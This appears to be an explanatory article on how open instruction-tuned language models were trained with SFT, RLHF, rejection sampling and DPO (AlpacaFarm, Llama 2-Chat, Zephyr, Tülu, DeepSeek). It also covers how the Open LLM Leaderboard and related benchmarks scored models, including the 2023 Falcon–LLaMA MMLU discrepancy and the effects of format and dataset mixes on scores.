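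AlpacaFarm tested two simple ways of using preference data, and neither improved on the starting model. One was to keep only the preferred answers, as MosaicML had done with Anthropic's comparisons. The other was to label answers as good or bad, as Koala's developers had done. MosaicML's data may still have been useful. AlpacaFarm's preferred answers came from the model that Dubois and colleagues were trying to improve, so it could learn little from them. MosaicML's came from Anthropic's models, which probably wrote better answers than a freshly tuned MPT-7B.

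It is less clear how much of PPO's gain was a real improvement. The average answer grew from 278 characters to 637 (the paper gives the second figure in tokens, but answers were limited to 300 tokens), and both the crowd workers and the AI judges tended to prefer longer answers. The crowd workers preferred the 7B PPO model to ChatGPT, which had been told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On a related test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%. Past a certain point, further optimisation raised the reward model's scores but lowered the human win rate.

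AlpacaFarm also gave a price for the missing data, $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. PPO took under two hours on eight A100s. The comparisons cost more than all of Alpaca, but not much for a company that had spent $200,000 on a base model. Comparisons by AI judges cost just $6 per thousand. A PPO model trained on GPT-4's preferences won 50% of the time when humans judged it, improving about half as much as one trained on human comparisons.

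### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 with chat versions trained by supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, on a scale no open group had attempted. Touvron and colleagues began fine-tuning with public instruction data but found that much of it was too uniform and too low in quality for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and had contractors write new ones, stopping at 27,540. They trained on the new examples for two epochs and computed the loss only on the answers.

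The Llama 2 team stopped collecting written examples after comparing 180 of the contractors' answers with the SFT model's and finding that the model's were often just as good. It then made more sense to pay people to choose between answers than to write more of them. Touvron and colleagues argue that SFT limits a model to what its best annotators can write and also teaches it the mistakes of the worst, whereas people can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves. Many on the team had initially preferred supervised data and regarded reinforcement learning as unstable.

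To make a comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and marked one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The fourteen batches totaled 1,418,091 comparisons, compared with 166,353 in Anthropic's public helpful and harmless sets by Meta's count. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents each, Meta's comparisons would have cost about $425,000, but most were longer conversations that probably cost more.

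Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. An answer that explained how to set up a Ponzi scheme, for example, scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Each reward model started as a copy of a chat model, with the part that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a score. Given a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss was

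L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Without m, this is the negative logarithm of the probability in InstructGPT's formula. The margin m depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. In one version, it was 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Suppose the chosen answer leads by one point. With no margin the loss is 0.31, but with a margin of 1 it is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The effect was small, raising the helpfulness model's accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. It was right about 81% of the time when one answer was significantly better and only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible.

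### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta then used the reward models to produce five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. The first four used rejection sampling. Meta sampled several answers to each prompt from the 70B model, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. This last step is ordinary SFT, as at MosaicML and TII, but the examples were the model's own answers, selected using a reward model trained on fresh human comparisons. The rejected answers have no direct effect on the weights.

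Only the 70B model generated these answers. Meta fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the selected ones, so the 7B version learned partly by imitating a stronger model, as Alpaca had.

AlpacaFarm had tried one round of a similar method and gained 1.4 points with human judges, which is within the margin of error. Meta repeated the process with new comparisons and better reward models each time, which may be why it relied on the method for so long. However, the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems because Meta had trained it only on answers from the previous version. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

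For the final version, Meta applied PPO after rejection sampling. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities p_θ have moved from those of the starting model p₀. It is the average of log(p_θ / p₀) over the new model's answers, which makes it the same penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Meta set β at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

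The score r came from the safety model if the prompt was marked as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and otherwise from the helpfulness model. Meta rescaled the scores before applying the penalty. Training ran for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 answers each. At about 330 seconds per round, training the 70B model took between 18 and 37 hours.

Meta also used SFT to fix a fault in its early RLHF models, which stopped following instructions such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. The team attached the instruction to every user message, had the model write answers, and then trained it on conversations that kept the instruction only at the start. In a human evaluation, the model without this training recalled such instructions in only 10% of cases by the fourth turn, while the model with it recalled them every time, up to the twentieth.

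### How much of Llama 2-Chat's lead came from RLHF

Meta compared its chat models with others on about 4,000 prompts, with three people judging each pair of answers. Llama 2-Chat 7B beat MPT-7B-Chat on 60% of the prompts. The 34B version won more than 75% of its comparisons with Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B-Instruct, but Meta held it back because it had not had time to test its safety enough. The 70B version won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%.

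These results show that Meta's annotators liked Llama 2-Chat, but they are weak evidence for RLHF because the models differed in many other ways. Llama 2 7B's base model was trained on twice as much text as MPT-7B and scored 45.3% on MMLU, while MPT-7B scored 26.8%, barely above guessing. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B identical SFT, switching to the newer base model raised the average score by more than seven points. The larger base models had closer MMLU scores. Llama 2 34B scored 62.6%, LLaMA 33B (Vicuna's base) 57.8% and Falcon-40B 55.4%, so the base model is a less plausible explanation for a win rate above 75%. But Meta's chat models also had better SFT data than Falcon, which was fine-tuned mostly on Baize's short replies.

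The test also suited Llama 2-Chat. Annotators had produced many of the multi-turn prompts by talking to Llama 2-Chat or ChatGPT, so some conversations contained Llama 2-Chat's own replies. The judges chose the answer that was "helpful while also being safe and honest", which is close to what Meta had trained for. Touvron and colleagues state that the set contained no coding or reasoning prompts, although their appendix lists a percentage problem about jelly beans as an example of reasoning.

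The hidden instructions given to each model also affected win rates. Meta initially gave ChatGPT the same instructions as Llama 2-Chat. When it removed them from ChatGPT, the 70B Llama 2-Chat model's win rate against ChatGPT rose from 36% to 44%.

One of the rankings was reversed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10 and the questions include mathematics and programming. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) lists a score of 7.12 for Vicuna-33B, which had only SFT, and 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers to AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, Llama 2-Chat had the higher win rate, 92.7% to Vicuna's 89.0%.

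Successive versions of Llama 2-Chat allow a closer comparison because they shared a base model. Meta measured each version's win rate against ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. According to Meta's reward models, the chat model passed 50% on both after the third RLHF version. These reward models were biased judges because Meta had tuned the model to score well with them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, but the last version still won over 60% of comparisons, excluding ties. Human judges, on different prompts, rated the 70B model almost level with ChatGPT, with a win rate of about 53% excluding ties.

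This progression is good evidence that training on preferences improved Llama 2-Chat, but much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, because Meta did not use PPO until after the fourth version. As scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT through repeated SFT on selected answers. The largest difference between Meta and the open groups may therefore have been Meta's steady supply of new comparisons, with the training algorithm mattering less. The paper does not include the experiment that would settle this, spending the same annotation budget on more SFT examples.

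### DPO removes the reward model

Two months before Llama 2, a Stanford group had found a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model or PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), start from the same goal as RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. For any reward r, the model that best meets this goal has a known form:

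p*(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) · p_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

It takes the SFT model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(p*(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

A preference depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that uses only the probabilities of the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l:

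L = −log σ(β log(p_θ(y_w | x) / p_SFT(y_w | x)) − β log(p_θ(y_l | x) / p_SFT(y_l | x)))

At the start of training, p_θ equals p_SFT, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.49. Unlike the SFT loss, this loss explicitly makes the rejected answer less likely. It also gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

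DPO needs two models in memory instead of four, and it generates no answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. AlpacaFarm's AI judges gave the two methods the same win rate, 46.8%. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable than RLHF.

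Ideally, the compared answers still come from the SFT model. For developers who reuse public comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the preferred answers, so that the starting model resembles the one that produced them. MosaicML had already done this with Anthropic's data for MPT-7B-Instruct. DPO would have let MosaicML use the rejected answers too.

### Zephyr and preferences from GPT-4

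Zephyr, released by a Hugging Face team in October 2023, showed how little DPO required. Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a stronger base model than the 7B models released that spring. They first fine-tuned it on 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-turbo, but the resulting model often capitalized words incorrectly and opened with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They filtered out such answers and used about 200,000 dialogues for SFT instead.

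Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which four models answer each of 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 scores the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer was labeled as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. This required no human comparisons, and the answers did not have to be Zephyr's own. A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100s.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, above the 6.86 of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that was trained with over a million human comparisons. On AlpacaEval it was slightly behind, at 90.6% to 92.7%. GPT-4 judged both tests and had also supplied Zephyr's training preferences, so the scores are weak evidence that human users would find it as good as Llama 2-Chat. Tunstall and colleagues report that Zephyr was much worse than proprietary models at mathematics and coding, and that they had not considered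 safety.

They also checked whether SFT was still necessary. Copies of Mistral 7B trained with DPO but without SFT failed to learn from the preferences and performed terribly. DPO replaced the later stages of the InstructGPT recipe but still depended on SFT, the stage that the open models of early 2023 had used.

### Fully open recipes and the return of SFT

By late 2024, open groups were publishing complete recipes that included preference training. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), earlier efforts such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 did well on chat evaluations but lagged on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems and IFEval's checkable instructions. The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 with its data and code. It combines SFT and DPO with a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. For tasks that can be checked this way, developers need neither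 human comparisons nor a reward model, so the shortage that held back open RLHF in 2023 no longer applies.

Training with SFT alone returned in a new form in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, and did not apply reinforcement learning to them. The 32B version did better on reasoning tests than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

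Like Alpaca's training data, this is imitation data, but the answers include the full reasoning, and R1's licence lets others train on its output. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones. The small models therefore learned from selected answers, much as Llama 2-Chat had through rejection sampling.

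## How the Open LLM Leaderboard computed its scores

Few developers of open models could afford a human evaluation on the scale of Meta's, but the Open LLM Leaderboard was free. People submitted open models, and Hugging Face tested them and published the scores. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, the company's RLHF team began the project after it tried to compare published models and found that papers and marketing releases gave scores without code to reproduce them. The team wanted to test every model on the same questions, in the same order, under the same set-up.

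### From a submitted model to a rank

Submitted models waited in a queue until Hugging Face's computing cluster had idle time. The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from EleutherAI, then gave each model the test questions and scored the results. Hugging Face published the detailed inputs and outputs, which users examined. *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, an early contributor to the project, describes users comparing MMLU scores among models of similar size to find outliers. If users reported a model, for instance because it seemed to have been trained on test questions, the word "Flagged" appeared in its name.

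In the spring and summer of 2023 there were four tests.

| Test | What it asks | Solved examples in the prompt | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Challenge set) | Grade-school science questions | 25 | Share of questions right, adjusted for answer length |
| HellaSwag | Which ending best continues an everyday scene | 10 | Share of questions right, adjusted for answer length |
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects, with four options each | 5 | Share of questions right in each subject, averaged over subjects |
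| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0 officially, 6 in practice | Share of probability given to true answers |

Hugging Face listed TruthfulQA as a test without examples, but the harness put the same six questions and answers in front of every item. The rank came from a plain average:

average = (ARC + HellaSwag + MMLU + TruthfulQA) / 4

The leaderboard averaged the test scores with equal weight, so a point on one test counted as much as a point on any other, however hard it was to gain. Three of the tests offer about four options per question, so random guessing scores around 25 on each and keeps the average above zero.

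### Log-likelihood scoring

None of the four tests had the model write an answer. The harness used log-likelihood scoring, which means that it attached each offered answer to the prompt in turn and read off the probability the model gave to every token in it. An answer's score is the sum of the logarithms:

score(a) = Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | prompt, a_<ⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the j-th token of answer a, and a_<ⱼ is the part of the answer before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The score is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, but the program computes it without updating the weights.

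Suppose answer A has three tokens and a total log-probability of −6, while answer B has eight tokens and a total of −8. A scores higher on the total, with a probability of e^−6, or about 0.0025, which is seven times B's. But each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so the total penalizes B for being longer. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −2 for A and −1 for B. B now scores higher because the model gave its tokens a higher probability on average.

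EleutherAI explains that the harness reports both the plain total, as "acc", and a length-adjusted version, as "acc_norm". The latter divides by bytes (roughly, characters) because two models with different tokenizers can split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens can also affect which answer wins. If A's three tokens are long words totaling 24 bytes, and B's eight are short fragments totaling 16, then A scores −0.25 per byte and B scores −0.5, so A wins again.

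The leaderboard used the length-adjusted score for ARC and HellaSwag. Dividing by length is only a rule of thumb, and Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that it often over-corrects and favours long answers. Oostermeijer's alternative uses an explicit assumption about typical answer length to remove the effect of length. This kind of bias applies to every model on a leaderboard, but it can still change their order if it affects some models more than others.

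TruthfulQA needs a different rule because a question can have several true answers. The harness adds up the probabilities of the listed true answers and divides by the total for true and false answers together:

score = Σ p(true answers) / Σ p(all listed answers)

In 2025, TruthfulQA's creators warned that its existing multiple-choice versions could inflate models' scores, and they published a new version (Evans, Chua and Lin, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*).

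### Falcon-40B takes first place

On 29 May 2023, TII announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* that its model ranked first in the world among open models, ahead of LLaMA-65B. TII called the leaderboard "an objective evaluation tool" and Hugging Face the definitive independent verifier of AI models.

Researchers soon noticed that the leaderboard's code gave LLaMA-65B 48.8% on MMLU, although Meta had reported 63.4%. Analytics India Magazine's *LLM Leaderboard Gone Wrong?* recounts that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised concerns first, and that another researcher, Yao Fu, then ran the test and found LLaMA ahead of Falcon. A user in the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* reported that Fu's code gave LLaMA-65B about 63 and Falcon-40B 49. A reply objected that Fu's program had the models write their answers, which the original MMLU test does not do.

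Hugging Face looked into the discrepancy with members of the LLaMA and Falcon teams. It published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, which compares three programs that were all supposed to run MMLU.

### Three ways to mark the same test

All three programs show the model five solved questions, then the new question with its four options, then the word "Answer:". Their wording differs slightly. The original code, by the Berkeley group that created MMLU, begins with a line naming the subject. HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, keeps that line and adds the label "Question:". The harness dropped the subject line and added "Choices:" before the options.

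The programs differ more in how they decide what the model has answered:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and ignores every other token.
- HELM has the model generate its answer, which has to be the right letter. If the model's most likely next token is some other word, it gets no credit, even if it prefers the right letter to the other three.
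- The harness, in the version behind the first leaderboard scores, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text that follows it.

Hugging Face ran all three on eight base models. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Harness (early 2023) | HELM | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 48.8 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Falcon-40B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
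| LLaMA-33B | 45.7 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 37.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.2 | 33.9 | 35.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 35.0 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 34.0 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.3 | 25.6 | 26.2 |

Falcon-40B scored 3.9 points above LLaMA-65B under the harness but 7.8 points below it under the original code, where it also fell behind LLaMA-33B. Falcon-7B went from slightly above LLaMA-7B under the harness to almost ten points below it under the original code.

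Three of the weakest models score close to 25% under the original code, which is what guessing would give, but 33% to 35% under the harness. They seem to give the text of a right answer a somewhat higher probability even though they can't name its letter. The stronger LLaMA models do much better with letters alone. When the program scores a whole answer, the result depends on the answer's length and wording as well as the model's choice among the options, so it can miss knowledge that scoring a single letter would show.

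A software fault also lowered LLaMA's scores. Users on the forum thread found that the harness converted the prompt and the answer into tokens in a way that put only LLaMA models at a disadvantage. LLaMA's tokenizer treats the start of a text differently from its middle, so if a program converts the answer separately and then joins it to the prompt, the model can receive a sequence unlike the ones it was trained on.

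It is unclear how much of LLaMA-65B's 15-point gap each explanation accounts for. One user expected the tokenization fix to bring the model to 63.7, which would account for the whole gap, while Hugging Face stressed the difference between scoring methods. EleutherAI's programmers fixed the tokenization and changed the scoring method in the harness at around the same time, and neither source gives LLaMA-65B's score with only one of those changes. Falcon-40B, which the tokenization fault did not affect, gained 3.1 points from the move to the original method, so the method alone could shift a score by a few points.

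The evidence favours LLaMA-65B on MMLU. It scored about seven points higher than Falcon-40B with two of the three programs, and its scores with those two agree with Meta's. This doesn't settle the overall ranking, because MMLU was only a quarter of the average. Moving to the original MMLU code raised LLaMA-65B's average by 3.7 points and Falcon-40B's by 0.8, so the change of code alone could erase a Falcon-40B lead of up to 2.9 points.

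Hugging Face did not present the original code as the one correct method. Comparing only four letters may help weak models too much, because it hides cases where they would have written something else. In the *MMLU blog post discussion*, a reader similarly argued that a test is unrealistic if it credits a model with an answer it would never give in a chat.

### The correction, and what happened to the fine-tuned models

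Hugging Face adopted the corrected harness, which now scored MMLU by answer letter, and ran the models again. The re-run was supposed to take a few weeks but was still causing problems when Llama 2 came out in July, as the forum thread *Where did all of the Llama-1-65b fine tunings go???* shows.

Hugging Face had removed many LLaMA-based models while it recomputed their scores, so people who consulted the leaderboard that week saw Llama 2 arrive at the top of a list that lacked some of its strongest competitors. Users in a discussion thread suspected favouritism. A Hugging Face employee replied that the company had worked with Meta to have Llama 2's scores ready on release day, and that it had paused the queue over the weekend for an unrelated change to its file system. Nothing in the thread contradicts this explanation.

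Other models had also received implausible scores. One user reported that Guanaco 65B had dropped in two weeks from about third place to below Alpaca 7B. WizardLM 13B, a LLaMA model tuned on Evol-Instruct data, was at the bottom with an average of 31.6, while copies uploaded by other people scored more than 20 points higher. At first the employee was "quite sure" that the low scores were real.

The likely cause was the type of file. Meta's licence did not let developers pass on LLaMA's weights, so some published "delta" weights, the difference between their tuned model and the original. Users had to add these to their own copy of LLaMA. Many of the WizardLM models had entered the queue labelled as complete, and the harness had apparently tested the deltas alone, which do not work as a model. A broken file still scored 31.6, which suggests that the scale effectively began near that score rather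 than at zero.

Hugging Face said it would remove the false results and add a column for the type of weights. Users soon reported that the LLaMA-65B fine-tunes were back and the other errors seemed fixed. The employee had first attributed the problem with Guanaco to the latest update of the harness, but the cause remains unclear from the thread.

### What the scores meant for an instruct model

The designers chose to score log-likelihoods rather than written answers for practical reasons. Lambert explains that weak models struggle to answer in the required format, so marking written answers would have produced erratic results. Log-likelihood scoring also let the leaderboard rank base and instruct models together.

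The harness didn't use chat templates either, and gave every model the same plain text. One user in the July thread compared this to running C# code in a Python interpreter and blaming the code. The complaint was fair with regard to chat quality. But base models have no chat template, and in 2023 developers often described an instruct model's template only on its model card, so a single plain prompt was the simplest way to treat every model alike.

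The leaderboard therefore hardly tested what fine-tuning an instruct model was meant to achieve. Lambert gives a HellaSwag item in which a dog runs around to avoid a bath, with four possible endings. A model passes if it assigns the highest length-adjusted probability to the right ending. Its score did not depend on whether it could explain how to bathe a dog, stay on the subject, stop when its answer was complete or decline a dangerous request. The leaderboard used the same tests for MPT-7B-Chat and its base model, and none of them required a conversation.

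Ignoring the written answer could also protect an instruct model from losing points over formatting. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) required models to write a letter, but Anthropic's Claude 3 replied in complete sentences despite the five examples in the prompt. Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with only a single letter. A strict program would have marked Claude 3 wrong for the format of its replies, whereas the original MMLU code would have compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM could not use that code for every model because Anthropic's service did not provide token probabilities.

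Hugging Face ran into this problem when it extended the leaderboard in late 2023. It added Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and two tests with written answers, GSM8K and DROP. In DROP, models read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate using the information in it. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that did well on all the other tests.

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP found that the evaluation harness was marking answers incorrectly. If a model wrote "10" and then started a new line, the harness failed to recognise the number. It also stopped every answer at the first full stop, which cut "12.25" down to "12", and no model was marked right on any decimal answer. Some of the better models followed the pattern of the solved examples and began writing another passage after their answer, and the harness counted those extra words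 against them. Hugging Face removed DROP after about three weeks. It kept GSM8K, but the harness ended answers to that benchmark at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models.

### How small changes of format reorder a ranking

Rankings can change even without a code fault like the one in the Falcon dispute. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) re-ranked 11 open models after altering details of MMLU that should not matter, and some moved by up to eight places.

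In one experiment, researchers shuffled the order of the answer options in three subjects, after checking that no option referred to another by its position. The chat version of Llama 2 13B gained 6 points and rose from ninth to fifth. Yi-6B, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI, lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth. The two largest base models stayed first and second.

Part of a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on how often the right answer is in the position the model prefers. Llama 2 7B scored 41.8% on the normal test, 66.4% when the right answer was always A, and 23.4% when it was always D, apparently because it tends to pick A when unsure. Llama 2 70B's chat version preferred C, and its score ranged from 41.8% to 75.1% depending on the position of the right answer. Every model tested had some preference like this.

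These figures come from prompts without solved examples, while the leaderboard's MMLU prompts included five. Alzahrani and colleagues found that examples reduce the bias but don't remove it, so the leaderboard's MMLU scores were probably steadier than these. The models they tested were also close in ability, so a difference of a few points can move a model several places.

Removing the subject line, replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", or taking the solved examples from another subject had almost no effect on the order, but the method of scoring mattered a great deal. This suggests that in the Falcon dispute, too, the slight differences in wording between the three programs mattered less than the choice between scoring letters and scoring whole answers.

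To reduce the bias, Alzahrani and colleagues recommend showing the model all the options and then scoring the text of each one, adjusted for length. The harness did something similar before Hugging Face switched it to scoring letters. The old method gave LLaMA a score that nobody could reconcile with Meta's, but scoring by letter produced the strongest bias of the methods Alzahrani and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that their recommended method is not fully robust either, and that they could not establish why the models have these preferences.

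Developers' own figures were no more comparable. Mai and Liang re-tested 25 models on MMLU with standard prompts, and their results differed from the published ones by up to 5 points, although Llama 2's were within 0.6. Google had compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 using a special prompting method for Gemini alone, which raised Gemini's score from 83.7% to 90.04%. Hugging Face avoided this particular problem by running every model itself with the same program.

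### New tests in 2024

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests. By then it had evaluated more than 7,000 models, and the best ones were reaching human level on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* also reports signs of contamination, especially for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which some developers had included in their fine-tuning data. MMLU's answer key had errors as well.

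The leaderboard's second version used six tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, and GPQA contains questions that experts wrote to be hard for people outside their field. MuSR uses long puzzles such as murder mysteries, and BBH collects 23 difficult reasoning tasks. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the leaderboard used the hardest competition problems from MATH. Models had to generate their answers on these last two tests. The harness could now also apply a model's chat template, which users had long requested.

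Hugging Face also changed the average. It rescaled each multiple-choice score so that guessing earns 0:

adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Any score below the guessing score also counts as 0. Suppose model A gets 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B gets 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to B's 25. Guessing scores 50 on the second test, so the adjusted scores there are 4 for A and 0 for B. B now has the higher average, 5 to A's 2, because only B scored above 0 on the written test.

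Some models moved by as many as 59 places when the tests changed, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first with an average of 43.02. Such large moves show that the ranks depended heavily on the selection of tests, but not that the old ranks were wrong, since the new tests measure partly different skills.

Scoring written answers remained difficult. For MATH, the examples showed models how to end an answer: "Final answer is", then the result, then "I hope it is correct". Many models put the result in a box instead, so the scoring program found no answer. The user SandInTheDunes raised the low scores of one such model in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, and Hugging Face confirmed that some instruct models did not follow the format of the examples.

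Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company re-marked all 3,751 models with a better program in February 2025. The average model gained 4.66 points on MATH. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The top four places overall stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

### What became of the leaderboard

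In March 2025, a Hugging Face employee who posts as burtenshaw declared the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" and directed users to other leaderboards, starting with Chatbot Arena. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it among the team's archived projects, with over 11,000 models evaluated since 2023.

Hugging Face now collects scores instead of producing them all itself. *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (InfoQ, 2026) describes the system launched in February 2026, in which each test's page gathers results from the pages of individual models. Any user can propose a score, with a link to its source, and the site keeps a history of every change. Developers can hide results for their own models. Each test comes with a specification for running it, and the *Hub documentation* describes a "verified" badge for evaluations that ran on the company's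 own service.

This spreads the cost and allows many more tests, but one organisation no longer runs every model in the same way. In June 2026, *Every Eval Ever* proposed a common format for recording results and the settings behind them, because scores still differ between evaluation programs.

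## How the dataset mix changes benchmark scores

Even with correct scoring code, an instruct model's rank could come from its base model or from the data its developer added. Wang and colleagues measured both effects in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (June 2023). They fine-tuned the same LLaMA models on twelve public datasets and on two mixes of them, then gave every model the same tests.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

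The main comparison used LLaMA 13B and six tests, most of which required a written answer. The tests covered knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), harder reasoning (BBH), reading in 11 languages (TyDiQA), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval). The HumanEval score here is the chance that at least one of ten attempts works, and the AlpacaEval score is the win rate against text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4.

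The first mix, called the human mix, combined Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The second added three datasets from OpenAI's models: GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. This larger mix has about 490,000 examples, and the LLaMA models trained on it are called Tülu. Based on the datasets' average lengths, ShareGPT supplies a third of the examples but about 86% of the answer tokens, while CoT supplies a fifth of the examples and about 2% of the tokens.

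The table gives results for the untuned model, seven of the datasets and both mixes. The five-benchmark average leaves out AlpacaEval, which Wang and colleagues did not run on untuned models.

| Fine-tuning data | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | TyDiQA | Average of five | AlpacaEval | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 42.3 | 39.3 | 28.6 | 43.2 | 33.6 | – | – |
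| Super-NaturalInstructions | 4.0 | 49.7 | 4.5 | 12.9 | 50.2 | 24.3 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| Flan V2 | 20.0 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 16.8 | 47.2 | 35.1 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| CoT | 40.0 | 44.2 | 41.9 | 23.7 | 47.8 | 39.5 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 15.0 | 43.3 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 32.6 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | 13.5 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 34.2 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 15.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 16.5 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 23.5 | 32.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
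| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 49.3 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 36.3 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human mix | 38.5 | 50.2 | 39.6 | 25.0 | 47.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Tülu mix | 40.5 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

GSM8K shows the largest gains among the fixed tests. To save time, Wang and colleagues used only 200 of its 1,319 test questions. The untuned model got 29 right. It got 80 right after training on CoT, whose answers all include reasoning, but only 8 after training on Super-NaturalInstructions. The margin of error at a score of 40% is about seven percentage points either way, so both changes are too large to be chance.

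The drop after training on Super-NaturalInstructions may reflect the form of the answers more than lost ability. A 7B model trained on this dataset scored 3.3 on BBH when its prompt asked for written reasoning, but 37.4 when it could answer directly, above the untuned model's 32.2. The dataset's answers are short, and a model that has learned to answer in a few words may be unable to follow a prompt that calls for several steps. But this can't be the full explanation, because the 13B model scored only 9.4 even when it answered directly.

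The Tülu mix had the best average but the top score on only two of the six tests, BBH and GSM8K, and on GSM8K it beat CoT alone by one question. Flan V2 was best on MMLU, Super-NaturalInstructions on TyDiQA, GPT4-Alpaca on HumanEval and ShareGPT on AlpacaEval. The Tülu mix scored about one point lower than the best dataset on MMLU and HumanEval, five lower on TyDiQA and 14 lower on AlpacaEval.

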